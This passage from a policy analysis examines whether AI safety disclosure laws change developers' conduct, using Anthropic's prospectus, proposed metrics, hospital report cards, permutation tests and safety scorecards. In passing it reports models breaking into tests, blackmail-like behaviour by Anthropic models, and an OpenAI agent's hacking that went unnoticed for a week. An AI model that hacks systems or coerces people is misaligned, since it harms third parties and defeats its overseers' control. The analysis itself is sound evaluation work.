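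The gap could have innocent explanations. Hubinger was giving his own estimate, while a prospectus has to represent the company, whose staff disagree. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, but a lawyer could reasonably advise against printing a figure that nobody can verify.

If Hubinger is right, the risk is large enough to be material. A 10% chance over a decade is roughly 1% a year, or 100 times the 1 in 10,000 chance in the earlier example of the $500 billion developer. The expected loss to shareholders would be about $5 billion a year instead of $50 million. But the estimate would do little to help investors choose between shares. Extinction would make shares in a supermarket as worthless as shares in Anthropic, so investors could not avoid the risk by selling Anthropic and buying the supermarket. Even a candid estimate of extinction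 risk might therefore put little pressure on a developer through its share price.

Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports. Within weeks, nonprofits suing several AI companies quoted the prospectus. The State of AI had argued before the filing that existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from rivals. In a prospectus, the same remarks expose the company and the prospectus's signatories to lawsuits. Anthropic still included its warning about existential risk, which suggests that the warning is more than marketing, but worded it so that almost nobody could prove it false.

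### What readers learned, and whether anything changed

Much of the alarming material was already public. Anthropic had reported the test break-ins in July, and had described blackmail-like behaviour in its models in 2025. Readers did learn a great deal about the company's finances and voting rights. Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, thereby acknowledging that much of the cost could fall on people with no stake in the company.

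Repeating known facts to investors may still be useful. Mine owners seem to have improved safety after they had to include records that were already public in their financial reports. There is no sign yet of a similar effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value around the time of the filing, but he links the fall to slower revenue growth.

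A week later, Anthropic added the most important new safety information, a warning that it might soon meet its threshold for faster AI research. Rijo found that the governance structure was unchanged, so revising the description of the danger did not change who would decide how to respond to it.

It is harder to tell whether preparing the prospectus changed anything at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, almost five months before the public filing. In the meantime it discovered the test break-ins and let METR's staff begin work on its premises. METR's arrival was a change in conduct, but no public evidence connects it to the prospectus. SpaceX's April draft already contained the warning about investigations, but in May the company was still offering investors a product with the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes.

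A company going public must publish every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Researchers can compare Anthropic's June draft with the October version to see which warnings its lawyers added or softened, then read the SEC's letters to see which of those changes SEC staff had asked for.

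## Judging afterwards whether developers' conduct changed

A government that wants to know whether a disclosure law worked needs a record of what developers did. Comparing Anthropic's drafts would show only how its wording changed. The government should start the record before the legislature votes, because companies may change their conduct as soon as they expect a law, as they apparently did with the EU's 2014 directive. It should also choose measures that don't come from the disclosure itself, because otherwise a developer that writes more will look more careful even if its conduct hasn't changed.

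### Six kinds of conduct to measure

A developer can improve any of these numbers without making its models safer, so an evaluator should track several of them together.

| Conduct | Who holds the data | How to improve the number without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results before release | Anyone who saves dated copies of the web pages | Test one version and release another |
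| Time given to outside testers | The testers and the developer | Give them longer with a weaker version |
| Delay between an incident and its notice | The victim, the developer's logs, the office that receives the notice | Monitor less, so that discovery comes later |
| Postponing releases | The developer's internal plans, and its staff | Announce an early date, then "postpone" to the real one |
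| Safety staff and spending | The developer's payroll and accounts | Relabel engineers who work on product quality |
| Results on independent tests | The testing body | Train the model for the test |

Little of this information is public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes a survey that five developers answered. Two reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+") for its technical staff working mainly on safety research.

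The date on a test report can be misleading. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that its summary report on the model didn't mention them. The changes may have been harmless, but an evaluator should record which version the testers saw and when. OpenAI answered that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had begun using it widely internally. A report published before public release can therefore still be too late to prevent an accident at the developer.

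Government offices are better placed than academics to study how developers use their own models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all involve private periodic reports.

For incidents, an evaluator should measure the time from event to discovery separately from the time from discovery to report. Suppose one developer discovers a break-in after a day and reports it five days later, while another takes 20 days to discover one and reports it the next day. Counting only from discovery would make the second developer look five times as fast, although it took 15 days longer overall. Slow discovery is a realistic worry. In its letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not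 noticed its agent's hacking for a week.

A postponed release is strong evidence of care because it costs the developer money, but the evaluator has to know the reason for the delay. Engineers may have missed a deadline, or a government may have intervened for unrelated reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. An evaluator who looked only at release dates might attribute that interruption to a disclosure law. Minutes of the meeting where managers decided to delay a model would be much better evidence.

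### How hospitals improved their death rates

Heart surgery shows how a published measure can improve while patients do worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass surgery for each hospital and, soon afterwards, each surgeon. The states used their records to adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who had examined a patient often knew more than the records showed.

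In an invented example, a hospital operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2 die, and 20 very ill patients, of whom 4 die. Its death rate is 6%. If it turns away 15 of the very ill patients, it can expect 3 deaths among the remaining 85, a rate of 3.5%. But if 40% of very ill patients die without surgery, 6 of those 15 will die, and total deaths among the original 100 patients will rise from 6 to 9. A perfect adjustment for illness would remove the apparent improvement in the hospital's death rate.

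Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found this pattern in the records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994. The share of patients who died within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states. That fall is not enough to show that the report cards worked, because the patients who received surgery had also become healthier. Their use of hospitals in the year before the operation had fallen by about 4% to 5% relative to bypass patients elsewhere.

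Dranove and colleagues followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, to find out what happened to people whom surgeons might have turned away. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, a sign of poor health, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points relative to other states, and repeat heart attacks also became more common. Healthier patients gained only slightly. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

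The study covers two states and at most the first four years of their report cards. Dranove and colleagues warn that quality might improve over a longer period, and they found one immediate benefit, which was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Reviews of the wider research are more favourable. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, report that most reviews find a positive effect on patients, although the underlying studies vary widely. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, found modest improvements in some outcomes and evidence that surgeons avoid high-risk cases.

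An AI developer can also choose which cases enter its figures. If a law requires test results only for public releases, the developer can keep its most dangerous model for internal use, and its published results will look better. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. For AI, that would mean reporting on every model above a certain size, released or not.

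### Finding developers to compare

Even if developers report their figures honestly, an evaluator has to estimate what they would have done without the law. Difference-in-differences does this by comparing the change in their conduct with the change at similar companies the law doesn't cover, but few AI developers are suitable for that comparison.

Researchers could compare developers above and below the legal threshold. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), only a few known models exceed SB 53's computing threshold, and they are closed, so outsiders can't download them. Most downloadable models below the threshold fall outside the law. The comparison would therefore also be between businesses that keep their models closed and businesses that release them. A developer just below the threshold might also follow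 the rules early because it expected to grow, or keep its next model small to avoid them.

Comparing the same developers before and after the law avoids that problem, but other things change at the same time: models become more dangerous, and accidents frighten managers. The law may also require what developers already do. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by SB 53 "are basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, similarly found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. If so, conduct might not change after the law takes effect. The law could still be useful if it later stopped a developer from dropping its tests, but a before-and-after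 comparison wouldn't detect this.

New York's law takes effect a year after California's, but comparing the two states probably won't show whether the laws changed developers' conduct. Comparing states worked for surgery because a hospital treats its patients in one state, whereas a developer usually tests a model once and releases it across the country. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, most of the developers it covers will already have spent a year under California's rules, so their conduct in 2026 can't show how they behave without a law.

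### Why three developers are too few

In an invented example, an evaluator measures how many days of outside testing six developers added after a law took effect. The three developers covered by the law added 14, 11 and 8 days, an average of 11. Of the three not covered, two added 5 and 2 days and one cut 1 day, an average increase of 2. The difference between the averages is nine days, which looks impressive.

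A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If the law had no effect, each developer would have made the same change whichever group it was in, so the evaluator can shuffle the six developers between the groups. The number of ways to choose three developers out of six is:

6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

6! means 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Only the actual grouping produces a gap of nine days or more in favour of the law, so the one-sided p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. Researchers often treat 0.05 as the limit for statistical significance.

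With three developers on each side, the lowest one-sided p-value the test can give is 0.05, however large the gap. It gives that value only if every developer under the law improved more than every developer outside it. If the outside developer that added 5 days had added 9, a second grouping would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, and the p-value would rise to 0.10. The test could therefore easily fail to detect the effect of a law that changed two developers out of three. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the law made things worse, can't give a p-value below 0.10.

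With six developers on each side, there are 924 groupings and the lowest p-value is about 0.001, so the result could be significant despite a few exceptions. Measuring more models from the same six developers, three on each side, would make each developer's average more accurate but leave the number of groupings at 20.

A low p-value wouldn't prove that the law caused the difference either. Shuffling treats the developers as if they had been assigned to their groups at random, but the law covers the largest ones, which also face more lawsuits and press attention.

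An evaluator may learn more by comparing decisions within one developer. SB 53's public reports leave out models used only internally. If testing before public releases became longer while testing before internal use stayed the same, the reporting duty would be a plausible explanation. The evaluator would still have to check that the developer hadn't moved testers from internal models to public ones.

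### How developers revised their safety frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares developers' safety frameworks before and after revision, following 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each change to what a commitment required, it checks whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned of the change and its direction.

Developers' own accounts of their revisions left out most of the important changes. xAI published no account of its four revisions. For the other eight revisions, the developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of the 392 important changes, although they mentioned the general subject of about half of those they missed. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. The new version removed the number and referred only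 to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere about 75% of the existing commitments that changed. They didn't identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

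SB 53 brought no clear improvement in how often developers identified important changes. They left 60% of these changes unidentified in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, and the two periods cover different sets of companies. Only two developers had revisions in both periods. Anthropic's share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

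Zhu also used a permutation test to check whether itemized lists of changes informed readers better than prose announcements. The lists omitted 61% of important changes and the announcements omitted 70%. The p-value was 0.13, based on only eight revisions, five of one kind and three of the other, which can be grouped in just 56 ways.

A change that a developer didn't identify isn't necessarily a violation, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to list every change. Zhu recommends requiring this, which developers could do by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic's Claude models helped classify the changes and ran the reliability checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. The models agreed less about whether a company had announced a change than about whether the change mattered. The study also measures what developers promise, and a developer could weaken its framework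 without changing how it tests.

### What the outside scorecards show

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including the data, the risks and the effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed thirteen companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

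Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average transparency score of 40, significantly lower than the year before. A longer article of the same name from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, adds that xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. An average can also fall because an index adds companies or changes its questions. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is better used as a baseline for judging the law than as evidence of the law's effect.

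A separate California law, AB 2013, has since required developers to describe their training data, and companies have interpreted it very differently. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI posted a short document with general descriptions, Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, and Anthropic gave the most detail. All three could count as having published something, so a simple compliance rate would be a poor measure of this law.

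The Future of Life Institute tries to measure safety practices as well as openness in its index. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and gave grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The table shows the overall scores and three of the six areas.

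| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F | F |

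Every company did at least as well on information sharing as on risk assessment and on existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling far more powerful AI. This fits the worry that disclosure is easier to improve than conduct, though the experts may have set a higher standard for existential safety.

SB 53 took effect between this edition and the previous one, but grades didn't rise across the industry. Meta went from D to D+, while xAI fell from D to F. xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer, which may have affected the grades. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last, but the evidence predates August 2026, when the EU gained the power to fine developers.

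A company could raise its score a little without changing how it builds models. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, whereas a government evaluator with access to test logs wouldn't have to.

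The final table sorts signs an evaluator might find. Even a sign of real change does not show that the disclosure law caused the change, because an accident or a competitor could have had the same effect.

| Sign | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managers delay a release, and minutes from the time cite a failed test | Real change | The delay costs money, and the minutes rule out other explanations |
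| Outside testers get longer with the version that the public will use | Real change | They have more chance of finding a problem before release |
| A developer discovers incidents sooner, even if it reports more of them | Real change | Better monitoring raises the count |
| A framework gets longer but loses its numerical thresholds | Safety-washing | It looks more thorough while committing the developer to less |
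| Results improve on familiar tests but not on new ones | Safety-washing | The developer has probably trained for the test |
| Published results improve after risky models move to internal use | Safety-washing | The developer has removed the worst cases from its figures |
| The safety team grows, but its new members do the same work as before | Safety-washing | Only their job titles have changed |
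| The risk factors get longer | Neither | Lawyers can add warnings without speaking to an engineer |
| A developer reports no incidents | Neither | It may be careful, or it may not be looking |
| A developer publishes test results before release, as it did before the law | Neither | The law may have prevented a decline or made no difference |
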